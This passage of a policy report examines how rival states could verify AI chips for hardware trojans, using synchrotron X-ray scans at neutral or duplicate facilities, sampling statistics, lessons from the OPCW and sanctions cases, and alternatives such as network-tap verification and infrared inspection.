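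Even a sealed beamline depends on the rest of the facility for X-rays, which arrive through a pipe from the ring, and for electricity, cooling water and timing signals. The safety system must also be able to cut the beam, and firefighters must be able to get in. The beam is probably the least worrying of these connections. Accelerator operators could spoil a scan by weakening the beam, making it wobble or switching it off, but they would find it very hard to make the scan show a false circuit that way. The signal cables are more dangerous because a cable that brings timing signals in might also carry data out. The rivals could insist on links that physically work in only one direction. These points are inferences from how beamlines work, and nobody seems to have designed one for this purpose.

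Harack and colleagues note that if the cameras and alarms in an isolated data centre have no outside connection, someone abroad can't tell whether they are still working properly, but a connection could leak secrets. The problem is easier to solve at a beamline. Each scan lasts only hours or days, so inspectors from both sides can stay for all of it and take home only what the agreement allows. They would still have to guard or reseal the room between scans.

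The right to wipe the memory would also need different rules at a beamline. In a data centre, it protects secrets if somebody attacks the site, but here the inspected state could use it to destroy a scan that was about to reveal a trojan. The specimen would usually survive, so the agreement could require another scan after any wipe and treat repeated wipes as a breach.

Harack and colleagues warn that having to verify every inch of an existing building might use up some of the savings from not building a new one. The rivals could limit this work by building a new shielded room inside the experimental hall, with people from both sides watching. They would still have to check where the room's pipes and cables go, but not every office and workshop on the site.

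### Could an existing light source do the work?

The Swiss Light Source is the obvious candidate on technical grounds, given its chip images and the upgrade to its ring. It belongs to a Swiss federal institute, so the Swiss state has the final say over its building and budget. China might object that the best-known chip scans there were a joint project with an American university, or that Switzerland adopted EU sanctions against Russia. Both objections would probably come up in negotiations, though neither is evidence that the institute would falsify a scan.

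SESAME is more interesting politically but cannot currently do this work. Its tomography beamline received its first users in February 2024 and specialises in microtomography, which shows details around a thousandth of a millimetre across. The fine wires in a modern chip are far smaller than that.

SESAME's ring is also poorly suited to ptychography. Physicists describe an electron beam partly by its emittance, which is roughly its width multiplied by the angle at which it spreads. X-rays become fully coherent only when the emittance is as small as about

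λ / 4π

where λ is the wavelength. At 0.2 nanometres, about the wavelength used in the Swiss chip scans, this comes to 0.016 nanometre-radians. SESAME's emittance is 26 nanometre-radians, or about 1,600 times larger, so only a very small share of its X-rays would be useful. A better beamline could not fully make up for that.

The European Synchrotron (ESRF) in Grenoble is technically more promising. According to its *Important Update* (2025), ESRF has run a new source for more than five years, and its member states have provided extra money for a nano-imaging beamline for life sciences. But based on the shares listed in ESRF's *Members and associates*, France, Germany, Italy and Britain provide about three-quarters of the budget. All four are American allies, so China is unlikely to consider ESRF neutral. European XFEL has the same political difficulty, and it produces short, intense flashes,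 whereas the chip scans used a steadier beam. CERN runs no X-ray source for this kind of imaging, so it is useful here only as a political precedent.

Ordinary access rules don't suit inspectors, because a facility could reject their proposals. European XFEL awards time for scientific excellence, and it approved only about 30 per cent of the proposals in a call it launched in 2024. SESAME's review committee generally awards time to 50 to 60 per cent of projects. The Swiss Light Source and the ESRF already sell time to companies that want to keep their results private. European XFEL also intends to let industrial users pay for access, but only in the long term. The rivals wouldn't have to compete on scientific merit or publish their results if they bought time, but the host's staff would still run the equipment.

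Inspectors would also need a lot of beam time. Even after a fortyfold gain in speed, a fine scan of one square millimetre would take about 940 hours, or nearly six weeks. The average experiment at European XFEL in 2024 received 102 hours. Its accelerator delivered X-rays to experiments for 4,864 hours that year, and a beamline running for that long could complete only five of these scans. Even a modest inspection programme might therefore need its own beamline. It would also need another facility during long shutdowns, such as the one European XFEL planned from June 2025 to March 2026.

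### What happened to Russia's memberships

The best evidence of what happens when the owners of a shared facility fall out comes from the ESRF after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia had joined the ESRF in June 2014 (ESRF, 2014). In March 2022, the ESRF's Council held an extraordinary meeting, which Russia declined to attend. The other members suspended new collaborations with Russian institutes and stopped inviting Russian organisations to join advisory bodies (ESRF, 2022). Russia is still on the ESRF's list of members, with a 6 per cent share.

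Russia had a much larger stake in European XFEL. It paid 26 per cent of the construction costs, according to the German science news service idw, and its Kurchatov Institute still holds 26 per cent of the company. According to the management report for 2024, shareholder meetings continue without restrictions and shareholders still vote on important decisions. But under EU sanctions, European XFEL does not admit users affiliated with Russian institutions.

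FAIR, an accelerator centre in Germany, has a similar arrangement with the Russian state company Rosatom. Rosatom remains a shareholder because independent lawyers found no legal grounds to exclude it. FAIR has cancelled its contracts with Russian suppliers and is buying most of the replacement components in Europe.

These shareholders kept their legal rights but lost much of the practical cooperation. An inspecting state needs that cooperation, because a shareholder vote is no use if its inspectors cannot enter the experimental hall.

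CERN ended its cooperation with Russian institutions on 30 November 2024, but CERN (2023) stated that it would continue to work with Russian scientists affiliated elsewhere. European XFEL's ban also depends on affiliation. Bans based on affiliation are fairer to individual scientists than bans on a whole nationality, but inspectors normally work for their governments, so they would be among the first to lose access.

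CERN also voted on whether to end its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international organisation based near Moscow. Meduza (2024), citing the outlet T-invariant, reports that 13 of CERN's 23 member states voted to end it in June 2024. The agreement survived because ending it required a two-thirds majority, or 16 votes. An international organisation may be easier to keep working with than a national institute, but three more votes would have ended this relationship. Neither rival would want its inspectors' access to depend on such a vote, so the agreement governing a joint facility should prevent other members from excluding either rival.

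These cases are an imperfect guide to how a neutral host would behave, because most of the countries involved supported Ukraine and none of the centres had promised Russia access for arms inspections. CERN also has a long record of cooperation across political divides. It signed its first agreements with Soviet laboratories in the 1960s, according to Swissinfo, although it suspended cooperation with Yugoslavia in 1992. A neutral host might resist pressure better than these centres did. But the rivals are most likely to need a scan when relations are at their worst, which is also when each would press the host to shut the other out.

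### Enemies on the same council

SESAME is the most encouraging precedent. Its members are Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, Palestine and Türkiye, and it has kept working even though some of them are in conflict. UNESCO, a United Nations agency, holds its statutes. The United States, China and Russia are observers.

SESAME's record shows that hostile governments can share ownership of a synchrotron, but not that they would believe its measurements of each other's weapons or chips. Its users have studied batteries, polluted soil and ancient teeth, and no member has had to use their results to decide whether another was breaking a treaty. A false result in a soil study would also give nobody a military advantage.

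Keeping the members together has been difficult even with such low stakes. In 2012, Iran, Israel, Jordan and Türkiye each promised $5 million towards SESAME's construction and equipment. Lausi and colleagues reported in 2025 that Iran had not yet been able to pay and that Pakistan had indicated that it was inclined to leave. The National reports that sanctions have also prevented Iran from paying its dues, and that SESAME has suffered seriously as a result.

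### Sanctions and export controls

European XFEL's experience shows how a country outside the facility can block payments to it. The Kurchatov Institute used to send its contributions through Gazprombank, which the United States sanctioned in late 2024. According to a legal opinion, the transfer was lawful because the EU had sanctioned neither the institute nor the bank. The Russian contribution for 2024 still hadn't arrived when European XFEL's managers signed their report in February 2025.

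European XFEL had received 82 per cent of its contributions for the year, and its managers expected its reserves to cover any shortfall through 2026. A joint beamline with only two funders could not absorb a missing contribution so easily. The rivals could pay several years' costs in advance into an account that neither could freeze alone, but a neutral bank might still worry about American sanctions.

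Export controls could also affect the chips and the inspectors. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Under its rules, sharing controlled technical information with a foreign citizen can count as an export even if nothing crosses a border. Showing a Chinese inspector a scan that reveals the layout of an American AI chip might therefore require a licence. Companies that supply detectors or computers might also need permission to sell to a beamline partly owned by a Chinese institute.

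Governments can exempt a facility from sanctions before a crisis. Science|Business reports that EU sanctions against Russia already contained an explicit exception for ITER, the international fusion project in France, before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. An inspection agreement would need similar exceptions for payments, specimens, inspectors and spare parts. Both rivals, the host country and any country that supplied essential equipment would have to write them into law. The ITER exception is a useful precedent, but the other partners have a practical reason to keep it because Russia supplies components for the project. Legislators might find it harder to defend an exception for a rival's inspectors.

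### A new beamline or a new ring?

A dedicated beamline at an existing ring would almost certainly be much cheaper than a new synchrotron. The comparison is rough because nobody seems to have published an official cost for a beamline designed for chip inspections. Judging by the scale of such instruments, the optics, stage, detector and shielded room might cost tens of millions of euros, and duplicate security equipment would add to that.

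Recent cuts at the ESRF give a better idea of the running costs. In December 2025, the ESRF told users that its Council had ordered a reduction of €5 million a year. The measures included suspending two beamlines, halving the time on two more and closing the ESRF for a week each year. If all the savings came from the beamlines, they would average about €1.7 million a year for each full beamline. The true figure is probably lower, because the closure also saves money. This estimate leaves out the cost of running the ring, and two teams of inspectors would need more staff than an ordinary experiment.

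SESAME shows that states can build a ring cheaply, but that it can take many years. Israel, Jordan and Türkiye each pledged $5 million and then provided money, the EU added €5 million for magnets, and Italy gave €1 million for accelerating cavities. These sums cover only part of the cost. Jordan also paid for the building, Germany donated parts of an old Berlin synchrotron, and other countries supplied most of the beamline components. Workers broke ground in January 2003, the roof later collapsed in a snowstorm, and the first users arrived in July 2018, more than 15 years after construction began.

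A top-class facility costs far more. European XFEL is a 3.4-kilometre linear machine, so its costs are not a direct guide to the price of a ring, but they give a sense of the scale of a large international light source. At the end of 2024, its buildings, equipment and other fixed assets had a book value of about €838 million, after years of depreciation. Its approved operating budget for 2025 was €154.6 million. The shareholders' company was formed in September 2009, and the facility has produced X-ray flashes since 2017.

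An agreement that had to start soon could not wait for a new facility. Building a beamline at a working ring should take a few years, although negotiating joint control might take just as long. Space may become available at the ESRF, which is withdrawing two beamlines from its public programme. An international body would also need time to organise itself. SESAME's founders set up an interim council in 1999, but the organisation did not formally exist until 2004.

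A new ring would give the rivals more control over the accelerator and its site, but it would still be in some country's territory. For the same money, they could probably build joint beamlines at two or more existing rings in different countries. If one host closed its beamline or shut out an inspector, the rivals could take the next specimen to another.

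## Can two facilities check each other by imaging the same chips?

Duplicate imaging means scanning the same specimen, or chips from the same batch, at two or more facilities under different control. If neither facility knows what the other found, a dishonest one runs a real risk that the other will contradict it. This holds even when neither government fully trusts either facility. Duplicate imaging is less effective at catching mistakes that both facilities make.

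Each rival could use its own facility rather than a neutral one. China has a newest-generation synchrotron, the High Energy Photon Source near Beijing. The inspecting state would normally trust its own laboratory's results, so the inspected state's scan would mainly protect against a false accusation. If the inspected state won't expose its design to a rival's laboratory, the rivals could use two neutral facilities.

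### Two scans, step by step

Nobody seems to have tried this with chips at synchrotrons. A workable order might be:

1. The inspected state lists the serial number of every chip in the batch.
2. Each government publishes a commitment to a secret random number. Both then reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which chips to draw.
3. Inspectors from both sides photograph and seal the chosen chips, then watch technicians cut the specimens.
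4. The first facility scans a specimen and publishes a commitment to its raw data and its finding, but reveals neither.
5. A joint team seals the specimen again and takes it to the second facility.
6. The second facility scans it and publishes its own commitment.
7. Both facilities reveal their data and findings on the same day.
8. If they disagree, a third facility scans the disputed place.

The commitments in step 2 stop either government from steering the draw by choosing its number after hearing the other's. In step 4, as with the reference design, the fingerprint has to cover a long random number as well as the finding, because a rival could easily guess a finding such as "clean". Harack and colleagues suggest using several fingerprint algorithms in parallel where a commitment has to be extremely credible.

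Once both facilities have committed to their results, it hardly matters who reveals first. A government could still refuse to reveal a result it regrets, so the agreement should treat a refusal as a failed inspection.

If the second facility knew the first facility's result, it could copy that result or prepare a forgery to contradict it. Keeping the result secret makes both much harder. It also helps expose simulated data, because a forger who works from the reference design can't know where the flaws in the real chip's wiring are, and a genuine scan of the same piece will show them.

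*Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on secure chips for blockchain systems, outlines a similar procedure. The maker registers a batch on a public ledger, and the batch may include some deliberately altered chips. A public source of random numbers picks the chips for analysis, the laboratories post their results, and the organisers then reveal which chips they had altered. Buyers receive random chips from the rest. The participants say they did not finish the protocol. They assumed that the analysis destroys the chip, so one problem was what to do if a laboratory flags a chip that is not on the list of altered ones. If the chip survives the analysis, a second facility can examine it.

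### The same piece or another chip?

Scanning the same specimen at both facilities gives the clearest comparison, because both images should show the same circuitry, including its flaws. But someone could swap or damage the specimen as it travels between them.

Inspectors can identify the chip reliably before anyone cuts it. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* discusses physically unclonable functions, which are circuits that respond differently on every chip because of tiny manufacturing variations. Inspectors could read that response and check it against a register. The circuit stops working once the chip is cut, so inspectors then have to rely on seals and photographs to track the specimen. For chip registers, Harack and colleagues mention adhesive glitter and photographs as a surprisingly low-tech option. The same method would suit a specimen container,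 since a random pattern of glitter is hard to reproduce. If the two facilities' images showed different flaws, inspectors would know that the specimen had been swapped, but not who swapped it.

The other difficulty is that too much repeated X-ray exposure can deform a chip. If the second image doesn't match the design, the discrepancy might have arisen at the factory, in transit or during the first scan. Inspectors could toss a coin for each specimen to decide which facility scans it first. If mismatches keep appearing in the second scan wherever it takes place, exposure or transport is the likely cause. If they appear at one facility regardless of the order, that facility would need to explain them. A quick coarse scan on departure and another on arrival would help show when any large change occurred.

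Sending different chips from one batch to the two facilities avoids both problems and lets the facilities work at the same time. But nobody can prove two chips identical, and *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) warns that a factory might put a trojan in only part of a batch. If one facility finds a trojan and the other reports a clean chip, both could be right, so a dishonest facility could always claim that the chips were different.

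The best arrangement is probably a mixture, in which each facility would scan its own chips first and commit to its results, and inspectors would then pick some of the specimens at random to exchange. Any specimen that raised an alarm would go to the other facility automatically. If a facility lied about one of 20 specimens and the inspectors exchanged five, they would have a 25 per cent chance of picking that one. If it lied about three, the chance of picking at least one would be 60 per cent.

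Few governments would pay to scan full square millimetres twice, but small specimens keep the cost down. At the speed assumed earlier for the upgraded Swiss Light Source, a fine scan of a piece a tenth of a millimetre square would take about nine and a half hours, so 20 pieces would take about eight days.

### How many bad chips would a random sample catch?

Two honest facilities can report only on the chips they receive. If inspectors draw each chip with probability p, and the batch contains n bad chips, the chance of drawing at least one bad chip is

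1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a sampling rate p of one in a thousand and n = 1,000 bad chips, the probability of sampling at least one bad chip is about 63 per cent. Aarne and Petrie give the formula for this in a footnote but mistakenly describe it as the probability of sampling none, which is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 37 per cent. Their conclusion that such a batch has a 63 per cent chance of being caught uses the right number.

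| Bad chips in the batch | Chance that a 0.1% sample includes one | Sampling rate needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 10 | 1% | 26% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% |

The 63 per cent figure also assumes that inspectors recognise every bad chip they draw. If they recognise only 90 per cent of them, the figure falls to 59 per cent. If they save money by imaging only one in ten of the sampled chips, the chance of catching a trojan by imaging is about 9 per cent. If they instead image every sampled chip but scan only a random hundredth of each, the chance is below 1 per cent.

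Sampling one chip in a thousand from a batch of a million gives 1,000 chips. Even at the faster rate, a fine scan of one square millimetre on each would take more than a century of beam time in total, so the sample for X-ray imaging would have to be far smaller.

Aarne and Petrie also want chips from each production line to go to randomly chosen test facilities, so that a manufacturer cannot steer its bad chips to a friendly laboratory.

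### When one bad chip is enough

If the batch has only one bad chip, the chance of drawing it is p. Sampling can deter a state that has to alter thousands of chips to hide a large training run, but it offers little protection against one that needs only a single altered chip to break into a system.

For a few very important chips, inspectors could use cut-and-choose, the method suggested earlier for sealed computers, in which they open all but one of a set and install the last. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* recommends combining it with any imaging method that destroys the chip. If one chip in a set of 100 had been altered, it would have a 1 per cent chance of ending up in use, but 99 chips would be destroyed for each one installed.

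The protection weakens quickly if the states need more of the chips. If inspectors open 50 out of 100 and install the other 50, they will miss a single bad chip half the time. If there are five bad chips, they will miss all of them about 2.8 per cent of the time. All these figures assume that opening a bad chip reveals the alteration.

Designers can also make a single bad chip less useful. Aarne and Petrie describe a device that contains security processors from different blocs and locks down if their outputs don't match. A simpler version might require signatures from five chips drawn at random from one batch. If half the batch were bad, all five would be bad only about 3 per cent of the time, and inspectors who opened ten other chips would almost certainly find a trojan. Requiring five signatures protects against false statements but not leaks, because one bad chip might still send out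 secrets.

Inspectors must also guard the chips they didn't open. *Why Open Hardware on Its Own Doesn’t Solve the Trust Problem* points out that somebody could tamper with hardware between the time it is checked and the time it is used. The rest of the batch should therefore stay under joint seal from the time the sample is drawn until installation.

### Blind tests of trojan detection

The best public evidence on how often inspectors would recognise an altered chip comes from *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, in which Puschner, Moos and colleagues used electron microscopes to examine four chips made with 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre processes. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023), Moos designed the chips during his doctoral research. The researchers couldn't alter finished chips, so Moos made ten small changes to each design file. His colleagues then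 looked for places where the chip and file differed, without knowing what had changed or where.

Researchers removed silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer, which contains the standard cells. Software lined up the photographs with the design and compared them cell by cell.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
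| Area examined | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

(An earlier slide in the same talk reverses the numbers of added and replaced cells. The total is 40 changes either way.)

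The team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms. This is impressive, but the sample is small. The team found seven of the ten changes at 28 nanometres, which is compatible with a true detection rate of about 35 to 93 per cent. It found all 30 changes on the three older chips, but even that is compatible with missing nearly one change in ten. Moos also placed his changes at random, whereas a hostile state would choose ones that are hard to see. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), a later analysis of the same images, indicates that the 2023 hit rate does not apply to every kind of change.

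An X-ray facility might do better or worse than the microscope. The microscope covered almost a square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip in 36 hours, compared with roughly 940 hours for a fine synchrotron scan of the same area after the Swiss upgrade. But the microscope recorded only one layer, and the preparation ruined the chip. Puschner and colleagues considered X-ray methods more promising for the future, but still at an early stage.

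The US military research agency DARPA planned a larger set of tests that did include X-rays. DARPA's *Trust in Integrated Circuits* (2008) describes three government teams: a red team, a team that made the test chips, and a team that did the scoring. The contractors would have to detect changes with few false alarms and, in each of three yearly phases, examine more transistors in less time. One group working on X-ray analysis included both Argonne and the University of Southern California institute that made the test chips. That may have been harmless within one country's programme, but two rival states would want separate organisations to make the test chips and analyse them.

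### How much does a second scan reduce errors?

Suppose each facility misses 10 per cent of trojans, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that both miss the same trojan is

0.10 × 0.10 = 1 per cent

Now add a 5 per cent chance of a failure that affects both facilities, such as a fault in a detector or program that both use. The chance that both miss the trojan becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 6 per cent

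Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared failure. More facilities with the same weakness could bring the total down towards 5 per cent but never below it. A shared failure is realistic because the main Argonne and Swiss chip scans used detectors from one family and the same reconstruction package. Using different equipment for the second scan would therefore reduce the risk more than adding a third scan with the same equipment.

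A cheating state can increase the overlap between the trojans each facility misses by choosing its trojan carefully. If X-rays always revealed nine trojans in ten and never revealed the tenth, perhaps because it changes only the doping, each facility would miss 10 per cent of trojans, and so would the two together. A second synchrotron would not help detect that tenth trojan, so at least some specimens should also go through a different kind of test.

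A rule that catches more trojans usually also flags more clean chips, so false alarms need separate treatment. The table assumes that each facility misses 10 per cent of trojans and wrongly flags 2 per cent of clean chips, with no shared failures.

| Rule for failing a chip | Trojans missed | Clean chips failed |
|---|---|---|
| One facility decides alone | 10% | 2% |
| Either of two facilities flags it | 1% | 4% |
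| Both facilities flag it | 19% | 0.04% |
| A third facility settles any disagreement | 2.8% | 0.12% |

An alarm from either facility should justify another look, but not an accusation. If one chip in a thousand has a trojan, an alarm from one facility is correct about 4 per cent of the time. If both facilities raise an alarm, they are correct about 67 per cent of the time.

The location of the alarm is even more informative. In the 28-nanometre chip, the researchers wrongly flagged 360 of nearly 1.5 million cells. If two facilities each wrongly flagged that many cells at random, they would both flag the same cell in only about one chip in eleven. Dust and debris caused 161 of the 517 false alarms in the study, and the same speck is unlikely to turn up at both sites. However, a cell that is hard for software to recognise may cause a false alarm at both, so even matching alarms need a closer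 look.

### How chemical weapons inspectors use several laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) already runs such a system. When its inspectors send samples off-site, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse them. The inspected state can keep a portion of every sample.

The OPCW tests laboratories for competence rather than looking for neutral ones. Its *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries, including two each in the United States, China and Russia, and one in Iran. Many belong to armed forces or defence ministries. To qualify, a laboratory needs outside accreditation and at least two A's and a B in its last three proficiency tests. It normally has to take at least one test a year. A laboratory that fails can be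 suspended or lose its designation, and in either case it receives no more real samples.

Four laboratories were suspended as of March 2026. Both Russian laboratories received all A's on their last three tests, while laboratories in India, Japan, Poland and Romania recently received C's or D's. The grades do not appear to follow political alliances.

In slides on the tests, Havva Atas explains that a laboratory receives six samples and has 15 days to analyse them and report. It fails if it reports a chemical that isn't there, so it can't pass by flagging everything. Science & Technology Review (2003) describes the tests that earned Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California its designation. Other designated laboratories prepared and graded the samples, which contained very dilute warfare agents mixed with other chemicals meant to confuse the analysis. Synchrotrons could test one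 another in the same way with altered chips.

The tests also cover chain of custody, according to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, and the organisation doesn't disclose which laboratories worked on a particular case. That presumably makes them harder to pressure. Such secrecy would be difficult at synchrotrons because few can do the work and a scan occupies a beamline for days.

Control samples can cause political trouble. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov said a Swiss laboratory had found a different chemical, BZ, and used this to cast doubt on the British account. The OPCW replied that its own laboratory had put a BZ precursor in a control sample to check the quality of the analysis. If a facility leaked its finding on a deliberately altered test chip, a government could misuse it in a similar way.

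Chips are also harder to divide into matching samples than chemicals are. A chemist can stir a liquid and pour it into several nearly identical portions, but two halves of a chip contain different circuits. Inspectors therefore have to send the same piece to each facility in turn or accept that they are comparing different objects.

Six samples also reveal little about rare mistakes. If every sample contained a trojan, a facility that misses 30 per cent of trojans would have about a 12 per cent chance of finding all six. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its miss rate is below 10 per cent, a facility would have to find 29 trojans in a row. Because the facility knows when it is being tested, passing is evidence that it can find trojans, but not that it would report them honestly in a real inspection.

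### When the facilities disagree

If one facility reports a trojan and the other doesn't, the two governments should start with the explanations that are easiest to check. They can run the same open program on both sets of raw data. If the images then agree, the difference came from the software or its settings. If they don't, the governments can compare the flaws in the wiring to confirm that both facilities scanned the same piece, and use nearby landmarks to confirm that they scanned the same place.

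Next, both facilities can rescan the disputed spot with inspectors from both sides present. This should be quick because the accuser has already named a location. After the Swiss upgrade, a fine scan of an area 40 micrometres wide might take an hour and a half. The specimen can usually withstand one more short scan if the states have agreed on a total exposure limit.

If the disagreement remains, the two governments need a third facility. They should agree on a list of candidates in advance and draw one by lot, so that neither has months to pressure it. Brazil's Sirius, another new-generation synchrotron, might be acceptable to both Washington and Beijing. The staff should scan several places on the chip without knowing which one is in dispute or who has claimed what. The third scan has to produce raw data that both sides can examine, because a government is unlikely to concede just because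 two of its rival's allies agree with each other.

As a last resort, a joint team could delayer the disputed spot under an electron microscope. A fault in the X-ray detectors or reconstruction software would not affect this test, but the test destroys the evidence, so both sides should have complete copies of the scans first. The blockchain workshop suggested doing such work in public, as in some election recounts. It also asked whether a laboratory could stop halfway and use what was left of the chip to support its claim. If the chip is secret, inspectors from both governments would have to watch instead of the public. Stopping as soon as the disputed circuit was visible would leave them part of the chip as evidence.

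The rest of the batch should stay out of use while an alarm is being checked. That gives the inspected state a reason to cooperate, but it also lets the inspecting state delay its rival's data centres by raising repeated alarms. The agreement could set a deadline for each step and suspend any facility whose alarms repeatedly prove false, as the OPCW does with laboratories that fail its tests. If the specimen is too damaged for a conclusive result, the inspectors can draw more chips from the batch, although they may never find a trojan again if it was in only a few of them.

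## Could an agreement do without such a facility?

The surest way to avoid arguments over a chip scan is to ensure that no state has to rely on a rival's chip. If both sides must still trust some chips, the states could make them easier to inspect, watch the factory that makes them, or examine them in their own laboratories. The states must still trust something under each option, but a glass fibre or a locked door is much easier to check than a processor.

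### Each side trusts only its own chips

The most ambitious alternative comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya claims that an agreement needs neither chips that both sides trust nor deep inspection of silicon. In the institute's 2024 report, Scher and Thiergart wanted inspectors to check sampled chips against their designs. Cankaya would largely abandon that approach, partly because nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

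Suppose state A runs a data centre and state B wants to know what A's AI accelerators are doing. B installs network taps on the cables that carry requests into the servers and answers out. Each tap receives a copy of the traffic, computes fingerprints of it and sends B only the signed fingerprints. A stores the traffic itself. Later, B picks some fingerprints at random, and A has to produce the traffic that matches them.

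The check happens in a sealed room inside A's data centre. The room holds at least three small groups of computers, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party. They all receive the same records, repeat the AI computation, and check that it gives the recorded answer and breaks no rule. A short verdict leaves the room only if all the groups agree.

B doesn't have to trust A's accelerators, because B's own computers repeat a sample of their work. A doesn't have to trust B's taps either, because an optical splitter gives A a copy of everything the taps send out. A can compute the same fingerprints, so it will notice if a tap sends anything else. A tap might still hide a message in the timing or colour of its light, so A's equipment converts the signal to electricity and back to light before passing it on. Another splitter lets B's device confirm that A changed nothing.

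The parts both sides have to trust are the splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures around the equipment. The simplest splitter is a pair of glass fibres fused together, which inspectors can check with a microscope.

Repeating AI computations takes powerful processors, which are too complex for even their owner to trust fully. Cankaya would therefore have a small trusted chip control a powerful untrusted one. The small chip passes on the inputs but withholds A's claimed answer, so a sabotaged processor would have to do the computation to produce a matching answer. This assumes that A, which supplies the inputs, can't hide the answer in them.

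Checking records is also much cheaper than scanning chips. If 3,000 randomly chosen records all pass, B can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.1 per cent of all the records are false, whatever the total number of records. Computers can repeat such checks every day.

Cankaya's fallback is a zero-knowledge proof that a computation gave the recorded answer, which would remove the need for the sealed room. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one graphics processor to prove a single pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 3,000 proofs would take the processor about four weeks. That looks manageable for a model of that size, but today's leading models are probably far larger, and the proofs don't yet reproduce the exact rounding of AI accelerators.

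### What could get past the perimeter?

The fingerprints are useful only if all the traffic passes through the taps. Cankaya would divide the accelerators into groups of a few hundred, each inside a guarded perimeter with only monitored links to the outside. In a related proposal, Harack and colleagues would enclose groups of chips and put the verification hardware between the groups. This would work with older accelerators and with chips too complicated to inspect. They want both states to verify the hardware at the boundary, whereas Cankaya lets each state bring its own.

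A could try to send data around the taps by radio or along the power cables. Cankaya would use sensors, filters and jamming to keep such leaks below about a kilobit per second, since stopping them completely is much harder. At that rate, copying a 100-gigabyte model would take about 25 years. But A could still send out roughly 20 words of text a second, enough to run a forbidden model on a small scale and read its answers.

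The sealed room needs stricter protection because B's computers handle A's secrets there. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could matter. A deliberate computer failure can leak one bit, so the states would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate. The room might hold only three racks of equipment, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data centre, but Cankaya leaves open how to supply it with power and software safely.

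Training a model is harder to monitor than running one because the accelerators exchange huge amounts of data during training. Either the perimeter has to surround the whole cluster or the taps have to sample extremely fast internal links. A could also keep undeclared data in the servers' memory. B might counter this by filling the memory with random data and then asking for parts of it back, which would take tens of minutes for a group's working memory and hours for its disks.

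Each state also needs chips of its own that it can trust. A tap contains a complex signal processor that turns light into bits, and Cankaya says securing the supply of such processors takes years, even for one government. A state that imports them again has to verify chips it didn't make. It could X-ray a few of them at its own synchrotron or an ally's, since it would need to convince only itself.

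The perimeter also doesn't fully protect a state that runs its AI on a rival's accelerators. The taps might catch data leaking through the monitored links, but a hidden circuit could still make the accelerators fail on a preset date.

Cankaya hopes to install the system within weeks or months, at less than 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1 per cent, but nobody has built it yet. The paper is a working draft in which Cankaya invites experts to find mistakes and lists the threat model among the weakest parts. Still, the proposal is the strongest case for doing without a shared X-ray facility, because the two states would need to agree about cables, locks and guards, which inspectors already know how to check.

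### Could the chips be simpler?

If both states must rely on the same chip, they can choose one that is easy to examine. Harack and colleagues think such a chip may need to have far fewer layers and be much simpler than a leading-edge one. They expect this to reduce performance most in AI accelerators and the hardware that connects them, where recent chips have improved the most.

A simple chip would therefore be a poor accelerator, but it could sign statements, compare fingerprints or act as the small trusted chip in Cankaya's scheme. It would be less suitable as a guarantee processor, which has to keep up with all of an accelerator's traffic. Several slow chips might share that job, but then inspectors would have more chips to check.

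Inspectors could also check older chips with an electron microscope instead of a synchrotron. In the blind test at Bochum, the team used one to find all 30 planted changes in the three older chips. Many countries have such microscopes, so each side could examine its own random sample. The method still destroys the chips it examines, so both sides would have to trust the random draw and the seals on the remaining chips.

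An infrared camera can examine the chip that will actually be used. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes shining infrared light through the back of a chip and photographing the reflection from the metal nearest the transistors. Silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres, and ordinary camera sensors can still detect some light in that range. The signal is about 100 times weaker than with visible light, but a brighter lamp and an exposure of several seconds make up for it. The camera only needs its infrared-blocking filter removed.

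The images show memory blocks, input and output circuits, and areas of general logic. In Huang's image of a touchscreen chip 3.9 millimetres wide, each pixel covers about 1.67 micrometres. A logic gate made with a 28-nanometre process is only about 0.8 micrometres tall, so the camera can't distinguish individual gates. The images also don't show changes in doping, and the lowest metal layer probably hides most of the wiring above it. Huang still expects the camera to measure a memory block's size to within a few rows or columns, even on the most modern chips.

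Huang would combine the camera with a self-test built into the chip. A trojan could fake the right answer to a simple test, but the designers can make the answer depend on what the chip was doing beforehand. The trojan would then need extra circuitry to track that activity. Huang estimates that, on a 28-nanometre chip, a test that depends on only a few bits of information about earlier activity would make the trojan take up several square micrometres, enough to change the reflected light.

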